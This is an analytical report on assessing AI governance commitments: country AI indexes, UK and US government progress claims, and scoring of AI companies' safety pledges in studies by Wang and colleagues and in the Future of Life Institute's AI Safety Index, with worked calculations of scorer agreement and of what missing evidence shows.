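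An external assessment of open data supports the same conclusion. Each year, the EU's data portal compares how European countries release public-sector data and encourage people to reuse it. In 2025, the countries did best on policies and portals and worst on impact, which requires evidence that someone reused the data and that it made a difference. EUROSAI notes that even countries that otherwise perform well are weak on impact.

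The percentages also need careful reading because there are so few countries. One answer moves a result by eight to 12 percentage points, and the number of respondents changes from question to question. The results for citing the principles (eight of ten countries) and reviewing their performance (five of 11) therefore cover slightly different groups.

### What country indexes reward

The number of countries with a national AI strategy was still growing in 2026, particularly among lower-income economies, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Several country indexes award credit for having a strategy, which gives governments one reason to publish one. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) distinguishes indexes of AI development and adoption from indexes of governance and democratic values, and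 places a few in both groups. Neither type is designed to check whether a government carries out its own strategy.

The Global AI Index, from the British news company Tortoise Media, ranked 83 countries on 122 indicators in 2024 (Gulf News, *Saudi Arabia ranks 14th globally in AI index*, 2024). Its three pillars are implementation, innovation and investment. Despite its name, the implementation pillar covers talent, infrastructure and the operating environment, not whether promises are carried out. Government strategy, one of seven categories below the pillars, is part of investment. According to Cesareo and White's *Global AI Index*, this category measures the depth of governments' commitment by looking at their national strategies and spending commitments.

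A large announcement can therefore raise a country's ranking considerably. Saudi Arabia came first for government strategy in 2024 and rose from 31st to 14th overall, although it ranked 60th for talent and 42nd for research. In an interview for Arab News' *Saudi Arabia maintains lead in AI government strategy* (2024), White, who co-wrote the index, attributed the rise mainly to a $40 billion investment that the Saudi government had announced. But a country can also rank high overall without ranking high for strategy. Switzerland ranked 64th for strategy and 12th overall, and Israel ranked 32nd and ninth.

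Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index. In 2024 a country's total was the average of its scores for government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure, so the points a strategy earned under government could make up at most a third of the total. Rwanda scored 71 for government and Switzerland 59, although Switzerland scored about twice as high as Rwanda for its technology sector and far higher for data and infrastructure. Switzerland's AI strategy covers only the federal administration, which may partly explain its lower government score. EUROSAI's auditors, however, counted the same document as a dedicated strategy.

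Oxford Insights rebuilt its index in 2025 around 69 indicators and six pillars, with public-sector adoption now in a separate pillar from policy capacity. This brings the index closer to measuring what governments do, but a country can adopt a lot of AI without carrying out any particular promise in its strategy.

An assessment that uses a ranking as evidence of success can misreport the ranking. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by France's supreme audit institution, the Cour des comptes, does this when it reports that France rose from 13th in the Global AI Index of September 2024 to fifth in September 2025. These dates cannot be right, because France is already fifth in the index's table of 19 September 2024, which EUROSAI reprints. The 13th place presumably comes from the previous edition, which Upadhyay's *Global AI Index in a Glance* dates to June 2023.

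Between those editions, Tortoise added 21 countries and raised the number of indicators from 111 to 122. The new indicators could have improved France's rank, but the added countries could not. France's spending on the phase of its strategy that began in 2023 is unlikely to have caused the rise, since the state had used only 35 per cent of the credits by June 2025, nine months after France ranked fifth. Private companies and earlier public investment in research may have contributed. The rank alone is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right, or whether the government carried out its plan.

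The choice of weights also affects a country's rank. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024) places France sixth. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) explains that Stanford's researchers set the default weights in consultation with experts, but that users can replace them with their own. Being able to change the weights makes the ranking easier to challenge.

Erkkilä (2023), a political scientist, has a more basic objection to such measures. He argues that global indicators present AI as a matter of competitiveness, openness and competition for talent, and so extend older ideas about economic competition to a technology that governments call revolutionary. If he is right, an index can favour one kind of national strategy whether or not a country carries it out. For example, a country might fully carry out a strategy to protect people from bad automated decisions and still score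 low.

### Why precise wording still matters

Text comparison is still worthwhile, and the best reason is that others can enforce a precise text. California's SB 53, as METR quotes it, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so the developer's own words become part of the legal standard. If a framework requires immediate notice to law enforcement, a regulator can compare the date of the event with the date of the notice. Wording such as "may notify" gives the company no duty that a regulator could enforce. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI instead requires its signatories to define measurable levels of risk.

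Such laws could also encourage vagueness, because a company that faces fines for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may create liability, and add that it is still unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53. Public comparisons discourage vague wording by making it visible and somewhat embarrassing.

Comparisons also weaken the excuse that a commitment is impractical when they show that another company has made it. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less for saying how often they will evaluate their models. Yet Naver, a South Korean internet company with one of the lowest overall scores, says it will do so every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Anthropic sets intervals in both time and computing power. Other developers may have good reasons for not copying these rules.

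However, a text that promises less may be more honest. Google DeepMind writes that its capability levels for misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, are exploratory, and that it therefore sets no explicit criteria for accepting that risk. This lowers its score on risk tolerance, but it may describe the state of the science better than a confident threshold would. Anthropic's promise of outside reviews was narrow, but its limits were clear to readers. The reviews would cover whether the company had followed its procedures, but not whether the procedures worked.

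Lithuania has no approved AI strategy and Slovakia has no dedicated one, yet both are in the more advanced group in the open data assessment and rank above Romania and Switzerland, which have approved strategies. An assessor who finds no strategy should therefore still check what the ministries are doing. The comparison does not show that strategies are useless, because open data is only one foundation for public AI.

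A text that promises little deserves credit if it is clear about its limits. Google DeepMind, in its statement on misalignment, and Anthropic, in its statement on outside reviews, both make clear what they have not promised. By contrast, xAI's repeated use of "may" leaves unclear whether the company intends to act at all. Stelling and colleagues think flexible wording can suit a framework meant to help a company learn about unfamiliar risks. Such wording is much less suitable if legislators and the public are supposed to hold the company to the framework.

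## Scoring companies on public evidence

Outsiders mostly have to rely on AI companies' own model cards, technical reports and blog posts to find out what the companies have done. The companies choose what to include, so a scorer has to decide how to interpret missing information.

*Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 2023), hosted by Cambridge University, is the early model for this kind of scoring. It compared six companies' safety policies with 42 practices the UK government recommended for developers of the most advanced AI. The government published the practices in October 2023, days before its AI Safety Summit, and the companies released their policies the same day at its request. A team of 15 scorers gave each policy 2 points for every practice it met, 1 for every practice it might meet and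 0 for every practice it failed to meet. Anthropic scored highest, with 82 per cent, and Meta lowest, with 48 per cent.

Half marks for "maybe" make the totals hard to interpret, because 42 doubtful answers earn the same 50 per cent as 21 clear passes and 21 clear failures. But Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues put their spreadsheet online, so readers can change any score they dispute. The bigger limitation is that a low score does not show that a company broke a commitment, because the government wrote the 42 practices and the companies had not promised to follow them.

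### Sixteen companies at the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues checked whether the companies had kept their own promises, the White House commitments of 2023. Two of the four researchers scored all 480 items separately, each giving a source and a quotation, and all four then settled the disagreements. They accepted only what a company had published about itself by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They consider this fair because it lets companies control their own scores, but it also means that a pass usually depends on what the company says about itself.

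Company scores averaged 53.3 per cent, ranging from 83.3 per cent for OpenAI (25 of 30 indicators) to 13.3 per cent for Apple (four of 30). Apple had signed only in July 2024, so it had much less time than the others. The scores date from 2024 and concern models that have long been superseded, such as OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3. Google's entry was out of date even then, because the list of flagship models gives Gemini 1.0, which the company had already replaced.

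The clearest pattern is that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, scored higher than other companies. The six members (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) averaged 74.4 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7. Even the lowest-scoring members, Amazon and Meta, scored 13 points higher than IBM, the highest-scoring non-member.

Part of this gap is circular, because forum membership earned companies points on two indicators about sharing information. Without them, the gap shrinks from 34 points to about 30. Wang and colleagues also found that companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0 per cent, compared with 44.6 per cent for those that signed in September. The two findings largely overlap, because six of the seven July signatories are the forum's six members. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37 per cent. The researchers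 suggest that the commitments were a better fit for the early signatories' business practices. Large companies may also publish more, and scores based on publications can't separate the two explanations.

Some companies had published accounts of how they met the commitments, but the researchers did not always accept them. Meta counted its public releases about its models as information sharing, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but had not said that it covered the company's AI systems. The researchers praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. They also noted that such a page doesn't prove the actions are enough.

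### How far the two scorers agreed

The two scorers initially gave the same answer on 363 of the 480 items, or 75.6 per cent. That sounds high, but two people who tossed coins would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, then

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 when two scorers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict.

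Calculating *p*ₑ requires each scorer's pass rate, which Wang and colleagues do not report. It is reasonable to assume that both scorers passed items at the final average rate of 53.3 per cent. By chance, both would then pass an item 0.533² = 28.4 per cent of the time and both would fail it 0.467² = 21.8 per cent of the time, so *p*ₑ is 50.2 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or about 0.51.

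The kappa of 0.51 doesn't depend much on the two scorers being equally generous. With 117 disagreements and the same average pass rate, their pass rates could have differed by at most about 24 percentage points, which would raise kappa to 0.54. The researchers describe the agreement as substantial. On the arbitrary but widely used scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, 0.51 is "moderate" and "substantial" starts at 0.61.

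The scorers disagreed on about seven items per company, but only three items separate OpenAI in first place from Microsoft in fourth. The order of closely ranked companies is therefore not very reliable. The gap of about ten items per company between the forum's members and the rest is much more reliable.

The scorers settled their disagreements through discussion, but the standard was still not fully consistent. OpenAI failed the indicator on reporting limitations because its o1 system card did not describe them comprehensively. Google passed with a short section at the end of a technical report, and Cohere passed by listing the languages its model supports. Amazon and Meta failed the indicator on the range of risks covered by red-teaming because the scorers found no tests of tool use or self-replication. Anthropic passed, although the published reason for its score does not mention either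 kind of test.

### Two averages and 36 free passes

The paper gives two averages for the commitment to protect model weights, 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and Google and Amazon each met one, which makes eight passes out of 48, or 16.7 per cent. Adding Palantir's three default passes brings the total to 11 out of 48, or 22.9 per cent.

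The results section combines the two versions. It reports the 22.9 per cent average, but also that eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks, which is true only if Palantir scored zero. Leaving Palantir out gives eight passes out of 45, or 17.8 per cent.

The overall average is also inconsistent. One version's abstract gives 52 per cent, while the conference version by Wang and colleagues gives 54 per cent in its abstract and 53.3 per cent in its results. The company scores in the text average 52.5 per cent, because the scores for Palantir and Scale AI are lower there than in the appendix. These differences don't change the overall pattern, but anyone quoting the study should use the individual scores.

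Default passes matter more for watermarking, the marking of AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them. Companies scored 92.2 per cent on this commitment, by far their best result. Eight of them had no flagship model that generated audio or images, so the scorers passed them by default on all four indicators. Amazon also received one default pass, for audio. In total, 33 of the 64 watermarking scores were default passes. Companies that had something to watermark still did well, passing 26 of the remaining 31, or 83.9 per cent.

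The defaults distort individual companies' totals more. Inflection and Stability AI both scored 11 points out of 30, or 37 per cent. Inflection got four of its points by default, on watermarking questions about a product it did not make, and without those questions it scores 27 per cent. Stability AI earned its three watermarking points, so its score stays at 37 per cent. Apple offers image generation and had said it would label the images, but the scorers found no evidence that it had and gave it zero. Its score would have been 13 percentage points higher if it had not offered image generation.

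Removing all 36 default passes, including Palantir's three for weight security, lowers the overall pass rate from 53 to 50 per cent. Most of these passes went to companies outside the Frontier Model Forum, so removing them widens the gap between members and other companies to 40 percentage points, or 37 if the two indicators that companies pass by being members are also left out. The scorers probably agreed on all 36 defaults. If so, kappa, the measure of their agreement, falls to about 0.47 for the remaining items.

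### What silence proves

Many of the zeros mean only that the scorers found no relevant document. How much this reveals depends on how likely the company would be to publish something if it had kept the promise. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this precise:

P(kept | silent) = P(silent | kept) × P(kept) / P(silent).

Here P(kept) is the probability, before anyone searches, that the company kept the promise, and P(silent) is the overall probability that a search finds nothing, whether or not the company kept it.

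The numbers in this example are invented. If 60 of 100 companies have a bug bounty covering their AI systems and 95 per cent of those 60 advertise it, three companies with a bounty are silent, as are the 40 without one. A silent company then has a 3 in 43 chance of having a bounty, or about 7 per cent. If 60 of 100 companies protect their model weights properly but only 20 per cent of those 60 say how, 48 companies that protect their weights are silent, along with the 40 that don't. The chance that a silent company protects its weights properly is then 48 in 88, or about 55 per cent.

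| | Bug bounty | Weight security |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the company kept the promise, before searching | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of silence if it kept the promise | 5% | 80% |
| Chance of silence if it did not | 100% | 100% |
| Chance that it kept the promise, given silence | 7% | 55% |

A company's silence about a bounty is almost decisive evidence that it has none, but silence about how it guards its weights is nearly worthless as evidence. Advertising a bounty costs little and makes it work better, whereas a detailed account of weight security could help someone steal the weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this danger but point out that at least one company met each of the weight-security indicators, so some disclosure must be possible. If half of the companies with good protection said something about it, and none of the others did, silence would lower the probability that a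 company has good protection from 60 to 43 per cent.

Companies scored an average of 34 per cent on bounties, about twice their average on weight security. The bounty result is still the stronger evidence of failure, because half of the companies scored zero even though they had good reason to publicise any bounties they ran. But a zero doesn't always mean that a company had no bounty programme. Cohere mentioned an invitation-only programme and scored zero because the scorers thought it had given too little information, while Anthropic and Inflection received credit for their closed programmes.

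An assessor's confidence after finding no evidence also depends on the starting probability. Nvidia and IBM sell security services to other companies but do not clearly state that they use them to protect their own models. An assessor might reasonably start 90 per cent confident that such a company has a programme against insider threats. If 80 per cent of companies with a programme would keep quiet about it, silence lowers that confidence only to 88 per cent. The verdict should still be "not shown", because that confidence rests on a guess about the company rather than on evidence that it kept its promise.

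Some of the zeros for weight security are also odd because the commitment covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights, while Meta was scored on Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download. The commitment would still apply to Llama 3.3 before its release and to anything Meta kept private, but Meta had much less to protect than OpenAI.

A search can also miss documents. Wang and colleagues warn that companies often withdraw them or bury them several layers deep on their websites. In the bounty example, if the search overlooks one advertised bounty in ten, the chance that a company has a bounty when the search finds none rises from 7 to 18 per cent. Asking each company to check its entry before publication would be an easy remedy.

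Published claims also need caution. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI received credit for external red-teaming because they took part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event. IBM and Inflection said they had engaged outsiders to test their models, but received no credit because they gave too few details. Those tests could well have been more thorough than the public event, but participation in the event was easier to verify.

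### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and uses a wider range of evidence. It graded nine companies in July 2026 on evidence collected up to 3 June. Staff at the institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, compiled evidence on 37 indicators from company documents, safety benchmarks, journalism and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. This Summer 2026 edition was still the latest listed on the institute's website in early December.

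Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who directs a Beijing institute for AI safety. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's grade in each area was the average of the experts' grades, and its overall grade was the average of its area grades.

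| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
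| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The index gives OpenAI a C in the table but a C+ in the text. On its scale a C+ is worth 2.3 and a B- is worth 2.7, and the institute evidently rounds down, because Anthropic got a C+ for 2.66. OpenAI's 2.28 is therefore a C, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* also reported a C. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so it appears to have declined, but it missed the higher grade by only 0.02. Even if all seven experts had graded every area, raising three or four of their 42 grades by one step would have restored the C+. The institute also changed the test between editions by adding indicators on safety incidents and military use.

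The Future of Life Institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the experts agreed. It does publish the evidence they saw and some of their comments. It is more careful than Wang and colleagues about how it treats information that companies don't disclose. It chose indicators on which public evidence could reveal differences between companies, and it doesn't grade them on how much they invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose this.

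The overall grade covers more than whether companies keep their promises. The risk assessment grade is based on tests that companies have carried out, the safety frameworks grade on what they have written, and the current harms grade on results. Risk assessment comes closest to measuring implementation. In that area the experts found, for example, that no company had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model helps people cause harm. A company that kept every promise could still get no credit on two information-sharing indicators, one for answering the institute's own survey and the other for endorsing a 2025 call, organised by the institute, to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

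Axios points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the experts share its concerns. These views probably affect how harshly the experts grade, though they don't make the experts' findings of fact wrong. The grades most susceptible to this influence are those for existential safety, meaning how well a company is prepared to control future systems at least as capable as humans. No company got more than a D+ in that area.

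The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approach dangerous thresholds. According to the institute, Anthropic now promises only to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards in response to competitors. The institute also found that between 2024 and 2026 all four companies moved away from earlier bans on military use of their models.

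These changes in wording do not show that any company passed a threshold and failed to pause. One expert claimed that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the order in which companies changed their texts is not enough to establish that Anthropic influenced the others.

### Chinese companies and open models

The three Chinese companies in the index have not published safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute warned its experts not to read too much into this and gave them a summary of Chinese law. National rules require companies to file their algorithms with the authorities and assess security before deployment, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover. Technical standards are formally voluntary, but regulators refer to them when judging whether a company has complied with binding rules. A Chinese developer may do safety work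 to satisfy a regulator and have less reason to describe it publicly, so the lack of a published framework is weaker evidence that the company is not doing the work.

The experts could decide how much this context should count, but their grades are confidential, so readers cannot tell what they decided. They called it "complete passivity" to leave the control of highly advanced AI entirely to government guidance. The index gives Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek the same three recommendations, word for word, which suggests that the experts had little specific evidence. On governance, some experts found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. The lack of reports is weak evidence of good conduct, because people may not come forward if they have no clear way to do so.

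Mistral, the French company that came last, objected to the test itself. It told Axios that the index penalises open models. Customers can download and modify Mistral's models, so they can build in whatever safety controls they need, and Mistral argues that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. It also told the news agency AFP that the index's framework does not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral many times but that it had not answered the survey. (The same article swaps the ranks of DeepSeek and Z.ai, so it is safer to take the grades from the index.)

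Mistral's objection has some merit. One indicator measures whether a company prevents customers from removing its safeguards by retraining the model. This is very difficult to prevent once customers have the weights. Meta had the same problem in 2023, when Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues deducted points for weight security and misuse monitoring. But a company with open models can still test them for dangerous capabilities and publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy. Z.ai and Alibaba also release open models, and both scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

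The index found no published safety framework at Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. At the Seoul summit, Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had promised to publish one before the next summit, which took place in February 2025. On the Future of Life Institute's evidence, they broke that promise, which Alibaba and DeepSeek never made. Yet for safety frameworks the experts gave Z.ai the same D- as Alibaba, and Mistral the same F as DeepSeek.

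## Checking what governments report about their own progress

In January 2026 the British government published a progress report on its AI Opportunities Action Plan, along with a public dashboard covering each of the plan's 50 recommendations. The report counted 38 of these, or 76 per cent, as met. According to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*, a data science team at Number 10, the prime minister's office, built the dashboard, so the government was assessing itself. It deserves some credit for publishing the count, since a year earlier it had promised only that a unit would report to the Technology Secretary.

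### What counted as met

The UK government has described its progress on the plan's 50 actions in three ways. In the introduction to its progress report, it writes that it has "met our commitments against 38 of the 50 actions". In her foreword, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, writes that it has met 38 of the actions themselves. In May the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the House of Commons that "75% of it has been delivered", referring to the plan (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026). These claims differ because a government that promised only to consider an action can keep its promise without carrying out the action.

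In January 2025, the UK government agreed to 47 of Matt Clifford's 50 recommendations and partially agreed to two. To the remaining one, on text and data mining, it replied only that it had launched a consultation. In 14 of the 50 replies, it promised only to explore, consider or scope something, sometimes with details to follow. For example, Clifford recommended a service to spread successful AI pilots across government, with senior support and central funding. The government promised to "scope the development of a scaling service", which it could do by writing a short paper on the options.

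The results for data show why the distinction matters. In February 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the government had delivered six of the seven data recommendations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For six of the seven, the government had promised to explore the recommendation and publish details. On recommendation 9 it went further and published guidelines on preparing public datasets for AI, as Clifford had asked. It is less clear whether the government carried out recommendation 7. Clifford wanted it to identify at least five high-impact datasets that it would try to make available, and the minister cited published details of "kickstarter" projects that would do this. An assessor could count the datasets named and then ask for access to one. The second check is stricter than the recommendation, but researchers would care whether they can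 get the data.

The overall percentage also hides large differences between subjects. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) found that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. If the firm meant the eight recommendations in the plan's chapter on regulation, safety and assurance, the government met four of them (50 per cent), six of the seven on data (86 per cent) and 28 of the other 35 (80 per cent).

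The phrase "met our commitments" suggests that the dashboard measures the government against its own promises, which are often weaker than Clifford's recommendations. The entry on text and data mining rules, which govern the copying of works for computer analysis, is consistent with either standard. *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), by CMS, another law firm, reports that the dashboard lists reform of these rules as "yet to begin". In its reply to Clifford's recommendation on the rules, the government mentioned only a consultation, which it had already launched, so "yet to begin" seems to refer to the reform he recommended. But elsewhere in the same response the government promised to act to secure a competitive copyright regime for both AI companies and the creative industries, so the entry could also refer to that promise.

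Actions with several parts are harder to check, because a government can report progress on some parts and leave out others. The government promised to confirm funding for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and to consult on legislation covering the most powerful models. It also said it intended to put the institute on a statutory footing. The progress report records £240 million in funding, more than 100 researchers and tests of 30 frontier models, but it does not mention the consultation or the institute's legal status. Lewis Silkin writes that stronger AI legislation was not among the 2025 commitments, which overlooks the promise to consult on it. The government would have had good reason to mention a consultation, so the omission is fairly good evidence that it had not held one. If an action counts as met only when every part is done, this one was at best partly met,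 however good the institute's research may be.

### Twelve achievements sorted by stage

The progress report groups achievements by theme and doesn't give the status of each action, which is on the dashboard. The table matches 12 of the achievements to the recommendations they serve and sorts them by the furthest stage they had reached by January 2026. The stages, in order, are a document, allocated money, a service in operation and a measured result.

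| Recommendation | What the government reported | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Long-term plan for computing | UK Compute Roadmap | Document |
| 7. Identify at least five public datasets | Details of the first projects | Document |
| 9. Guidelines for AI-ready data | Guidelines | Document |
| 34. Framework for sourcing AI | AI Commercial Strategy | Document |
| 4. AI Growth Zones | Five zones designated, with £5 million for each | Money |
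| 18. Flagship scholarships | Master's scheme launched, undergraduate recruitment starting | Money |
| 25. Fund regulators' AI skills | Two funds worth £12.5 million together | Money |
| 29. Support the checking of AI products | £11 million fund, opening in spring 2026 | Money |
| 2. Expand public AI computing twentyfold | Isambard-AI supercomputer switched on in Bristol | Service |
| 20. Headhunt top AI talent | Recruitment team that helped the AI Security Institute pass 100 technical staff | Service |
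| 23. Support the AI Security Institute | 30 models tested | Service |
| 50. Unit to build Britain's stake in frontier AI | Computing time allocated, £8 million for a drug discovery dataset | Service |

If the dashboard counts all 12 as met and they are typical of the 38, requiring at least allocated money would lower the 76 per cent to 51. Requiring a working service would lower it to 25 per cent, and requiring a measured result would lower it to zero. These figures are only illustrative, because the 12 are not a random sample and some placements are debatable. For example, the unit in the last row was not due to begin its main phase, with up to £500 million, until April 2026. Moving it from "service" to "money" would lower the 25 per cent to 19.

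The government reports some results, but they are hard to connect to the 50 actions. AI now assists with a third of the National Health Service's chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. This figure measures how much AI is used, but not whether patients do better. Kendall also writes that the health service is using AI to halve treatment time for stroke patients, but the progress report gives no source or comparison for this claim. Neither the X-rays nor the stroke treatment appears among the commitments in the 2025 response.

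### Comparing a progress report with itself

Some claims are weaker in the detailed text than in a minister's foreword, and the detailed text is usually the safer guide to what has happened. Kendall writes that the government has launched trials of AI tutoring in schools, while the prime minister's foreword uses the word "announced". According to the section on public services, the government plans to launch tenders and preparatory work for the trials by March 2026. Kendall also describes the AI Growth Lab as one of several initiatives that create safe spaces for trying out AI in real-world settings, but the section on regulation records only a call for evidence about it. In June, Kendall said that the government still had to legislate for the Growth Lab (*Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, 2026).

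It can also help to compare a progress report with statements published elsewhere on the same day. In the progress report, the five AI Growth Zones, areas with easier planning and access to power for data centres, are "generating £28.2 billion in investment, creating more than 15,000 jobs". But in the accompanying written statement, UK Parliament's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone Designation and Delivery Update* (2026), the government only expects the zones to support "up to 15,000 jobs" and to attract £28 billion or more from private investors. The progress report therefore presents a forecast as fact and treats the upper limit on jobs as a minimum.

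The Lanarkshire zone accounts for £8.2 billion, or about 29 per cent, of the investment that the government said the zones were generating. It also accounts for more than 3,400 of the jobs, which are due "over the coming years". The government designated the zone on the day it published the report.

In July 2026 Narayan told the Commons Business and Trade Committee that the programme had supported more than £28 billion of private investment and that almost none of the finance was public (*Oral evidence*, 2026). He also said of Britain as a whole, "We have not built very much compute at all." He was arguing for the zones, and large data centres take years to build, so the remark was not an admission of failure. Still, an assessor should record the zones only as designated and the investment only as expected.

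Assessors should also ask what was already under way when a plan began. The government counts the launch of Isambard-AI in July 2025 as progress on expanding public computing. But its January 2025 response listed Isambard-AI among the machines that researchers would be able to use from early 2025. The launch added to Britain's computing capacity, but it doesn't show that the plan caused the increase.

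The free AI training is an example of how to follow a number over time. Kendall said in her speech that the total had risen from more than 1 million courses to 1.7 million by April. That means the courses had reached at most 17 per cent of the 10 million workers in the government's target, which was raised from 7.5 million.

A progress report also contains new promises to test. The government expected to offer Extract, a tool that turns planning documents into data, to all English councils or their equivalents by spring 2026. It also aimed for regional trials of another planning tool by May, and promised to multiply supercomputing capacity at Cambridge by six by spring. An assessor who notes these deadlines in January can check later whether they were met, even if the next progress report doesn't mention them.

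### Is the government's standard fair?

Narayan justifies the dashboard by saying that it lets people across the country follow progress on the plan. The government also acknowledges in the report that there is "much more to do", including taking the zones "from designation to delivery". There is a good argument for its approach, since documents, budgets and appointments are often what it promised and have to come before most services. The plan could hardly have changed national productivity after one year.

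The trade association techUK accepts much of this. In *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026), it describes the government's achievements as important foundations and sees particular progress in compute planning, Growth Zones, skills and new institutions. But the actions it considers closest to real-world impact were still in progress, including spreading AI pilots nationally, making AI part of daily public services and helping small businesses adopt AI. The unfinished quarter of the plan may therefore matter more than its share of the actions suggests. techUK is not a disinterested critic, because it takes part in the government's AI skills partnership, and this makes its reservation more telling.

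In *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, Li (2026), a professor at Bayes Business School in London, rejects the standard used to measure progress. He argues that dashboards track money allocated, programmes launched and reports published, but not whether Britain's growth is changing. He thinks unclear liability and weak methods for checking AI products hold firms back more than a skills shortage does, so a government could complete its training programme and still see little adoption.

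Li is right that readers can't answer his question from the dashboard, but the count is still useful. If the government had failed to publish its compute roadmap or fund its regulators, people would want to know, whatever happened to growth. The count becomes misleading when a minister describes it as 75 per cent of the plan "delivered", because most listeners will think of working services. The dashboard would be more useful if each entry gave the original promise, the evidence and the stage reached.

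### An outside count in the United States

A stricter standard leads to a very different overall finding. The White House published America's AI Action Plan, which has 103 recommendations, in July 2025. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), from the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, classifies those recommendations by what outsiders could verify on 27 August 2026.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
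|---|---|---|
| Completed a public administrative output | 7 | 7% |
| Partially implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

The same table can be summarised by saying that the administration has completed 7 per cent of the plan, at least partially implemented 59 per cent, or made progress on 68 per cent. The Wilson Center emphasises that there has been progress on a majority of the recommendations. It does not explain in the article how "in progress" differs from "partially implemented", so the 7 per cent completed and the 32 per cent without progress are easier to interpret than the figures for those two categories.

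Even "completed" means only that an agency produced something, whether or not it worked. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, set up tools through which agencies can buy and use commercial AI. The Wilson Center calls this one of the clearest outputs in its part of the plan. But it also cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that four agencies, including the General Services Administration itself, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. There is little evidence that the government buys AI better now that it has these tools.

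"Partially implemented" can cover very uneven work. The plan aimed to give researchers more access to computing power and to improve the financial market for it. A national research programme has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, but the Wilson Center found no federal spot or forward market, where buyers could get computing power for immediate or future use. The Commerce Department received 78 applications to a programme for exporting American AI, but by the cutoff it had not publicly named any package it would prioritise.

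Infrastructure shows the same pattern as Britain's Growth Zones. The Department of Energy chose four federal sites for a first round of data centres, and a nuclear agency selected a company to negotiate a lease in South Carolina. Two projects entered a federal programme for faster permits. The Wilson Center found no completed data centres, delivered power or shorter permitting times that it could attribute to the plan. Some of the work also predates the plan, since the department had identified 16 possible sites in April 2025, three months earlier.

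The Wilson Center attributes the lack of finished infrastructure to how hard it has become to build in America, and says it does not mean this as a criticism of the administration. That explanation may well be right, and it affects who is to blame, but it does not change how much has been built.

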